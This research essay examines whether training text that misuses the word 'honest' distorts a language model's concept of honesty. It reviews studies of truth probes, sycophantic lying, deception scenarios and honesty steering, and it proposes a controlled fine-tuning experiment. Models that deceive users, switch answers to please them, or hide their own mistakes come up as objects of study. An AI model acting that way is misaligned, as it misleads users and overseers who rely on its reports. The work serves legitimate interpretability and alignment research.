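The conjecture rests on one user's observations, and the user acknowledges not having tested a mechanism. Habit is a simpler explanation for the observations, since people often begin with "to be honest" automatically and still know what a lie is. A model may also separate the habitual use of a word from its meaning, as Olmo-3-7B did after learning to open its reasoning with "Chicken".

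Other research makes parts of the conjecture plausible. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added text about values from the start of training. The resulting models' priorities matched the intended ones 75% and 65% of the time, compared with 28% to 32% for models trained by other methods. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models in the role of a person talking to a counsellor. The trained belief persisted in other roles, and models that learned to see themselves as incapable answered "I don't know" more often on unrelated tasks. These results suggest that training text can affect values and behaviour beyond its own setting, but neither study trained models on text that misused a word.

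Papers sometimes stretch the meaning of "honest". The guide for human raters in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) describes honesty as text that mentions the assistant's limitations or capabilities. By that standard, a false claim about what the assistant can do would count as honest. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) uses a more familiar definition, "truthful, calibrated, and transparent about uncertainty", and notes that honesty defined this way overlaps with transparency.

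If a developer used the first definition to reward a model, the model would learn to talk about its limitations. It would learn the same thing if the guide called this "modesty", because the reward depends on which conduct the raters approve. A misleading label can therefore change a model's behaviour without changing what the model takes "honest" to mean, and the conjecture doesn't separate the effect on behaviour from the effect on meaning.

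### Does a model represent truth apart from the wording?

A concept of honesty would be harder to distort if it didn't depend on one word or phrasing. Most research on this question has studied truth, which is simpler. Researchers give a model true and false statements and train a linear probe, which turns a hidden state *h* into a probability that the statement is true,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·*h*)),

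where *w* is a direction that the probe learns. They often score a probe by how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that gets everything backwards scores 0.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes for truth on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4. But probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on sentences with "not". We would expect this if they detected that "Paris" and "France" belong together, since "Paris is not in France" also pairs them but is false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of sentence. Probes trained on simple facts were less reliable when checking a statement required counting or arithmetic.

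*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-analysed probes published in 2023 and compared them with classifiers given only the statements' wording. Wording alone was nearly useless on most sets of statements, so the probes did detect more than wording. But probes trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones were right 7% of the time in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in a 70-billion-parameter one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also found that more capable models represented truth more consistently across statements and their negations.

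Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered statements with typos, negation, unusual word order and translation into French and Spanish, then trained new probes on the altered text. The probes still separated true from false statements less well as the text became less like ordinary writing. This happened in all ten models, and even on questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. Because the probes were new, the failure of old probes to transfer doesn't fully explain the decline. But some alterations may have made the statements harder to understand, which would weaken the separation even in a model with a sound concept of truth.

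### From truth to honesty

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to honesty. Their probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five kinds of truth, including facts, logic, fiction and ethics. One ethical example was "I told the jury the correct information".

The probes scored about 0.55, little better than chance, at detecting what the team calls sycophantic lying. In this test, the model answers a science question, then a user who claims expertise and prefers a different answer asks it again. If the model switches, the team counts the new answer as a lie. But the model may have changed its assessment in deference to the expert, in which case the new answer isn't dishonest. In another test, the team stretched the meaning of "lie" by asking the model to pretend to be dishonest and counting its true statements as lies because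 the user expected false ones.

A probe trained on every kind of example together worked on all of them. But adding its general direction to a smaller model's internal calculations didn't make the model favour correct answers, whereas adding most of the directions for particular kinds of truth helped slightly. The model may not use the general direction, even though a probe can read it.

Ying and colleagues also found that later training moved sycophantic answers further from other falsehoods. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in both the pretrained Llama 70B and 8B models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in their chat versions. We would expect some change of this kind if the conjecture were true, but also if training rewarded the models for agreeing with users.

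Two studies measured honest behaviour more directly. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reworded scenarios in which a model could deceive someone. Honest answers mostly stayed the same, while deceptive ones often became honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) added honesty directions to Llama 3.3 70B and tested whether the model contradicted its stated beliefs under pressure. On scenarios outside the main experiments, the model's share of honest answers rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. This is the best evidence here that something in a model supports honest conduct across situations.

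There is similar evidence for "care". In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for care from descriptions of conduct. They subtracted the models' average internal state for other scenarios from the average for scenarios about care. The direction partly separated Reddit posts that people had labelled as about care from other posts, even in models that had only been pretrained. Adding the direction to the models' internal states changed their answers to a moral questionnaire. Later training strengthened the separation in Llama 3.1 8B and weakened it in Qwen2.5 7B.

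*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that relations among six moral categories, including care, formed early in pretraining and seemed to reflect the statistics of the text. Both studies fit the idea that text shapes moral concepts. Neither tested whether misused words distort those concepts, and honesty wasn't one of their categories.

### An experiment that would decide

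To test the conjecture, researchers would have to change how training text uses "honest" without changing what the people in it do. They could write thousands of short stories. In some, a mechanic admits that she forgot a bolt. In others, a clerk refuses to discuss a refund because his company fears a lawsuit. Four copies of one pretrained model would then train on the same stories with different labels:

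| Copy | Mechanic who admits the mistake | Clerk who avoids legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | "honest" | no label |
| Misuse | no label | "honest" |
| Control word | no label | "punctual" |
| No labels | no label | no label |

The tests would avoid "honest" and related words such as "lie", "sincere" and "deceive". Researchers could ask whether a customer now has a false idea of the repair, or which of two workers would report a fault that nobody else could find. They could also put the model in the mechanic's position and see whether it reports its own failed test. Separate questions would use the word "honest", to check whether the training had worked.

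If only the answers containing "honest" changed, the misuse would have changed how the model uses the word but not its concept of honesty. If the model also began to trust the clerk's reports more than the mechanic's, or to hide its own mistakes, the misuse would have changed the concept too. If neither set of answers changed, the training would have been too weak to test the idea.

The comparison copies matter because training itself changes a model's hidden states. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained models on correct or incorrect answers and could tell their hidden states apart almost perfectly. Further training changed the hidden states strongly whatever the content, and the direction that separated the two groups performed near chance on reworded questions. Researchers should therefore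 compare the misuse copy with the other trained copies and use several wordings for every test.

A model can activate its state for a word that the question doesn't contain, as happened with the features for "preeclampsia". It might therefore judge the mechanic by first activating its state for "honest". Researchers could test this by copying that state from the ordinary-use copy into the misuse copy and checking whether the misuse copy's judgements of the mechanic recover.

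The second part of the conjecture needs a different test. Researchers could train the model on stories that misuse "honest", then ask it to explain to customers a decision made purely to save money. If it called the decision "fair" or "kind" more often than the control copies did, even though the stories had misused neither word, it would have learned the general habit the user suspects.
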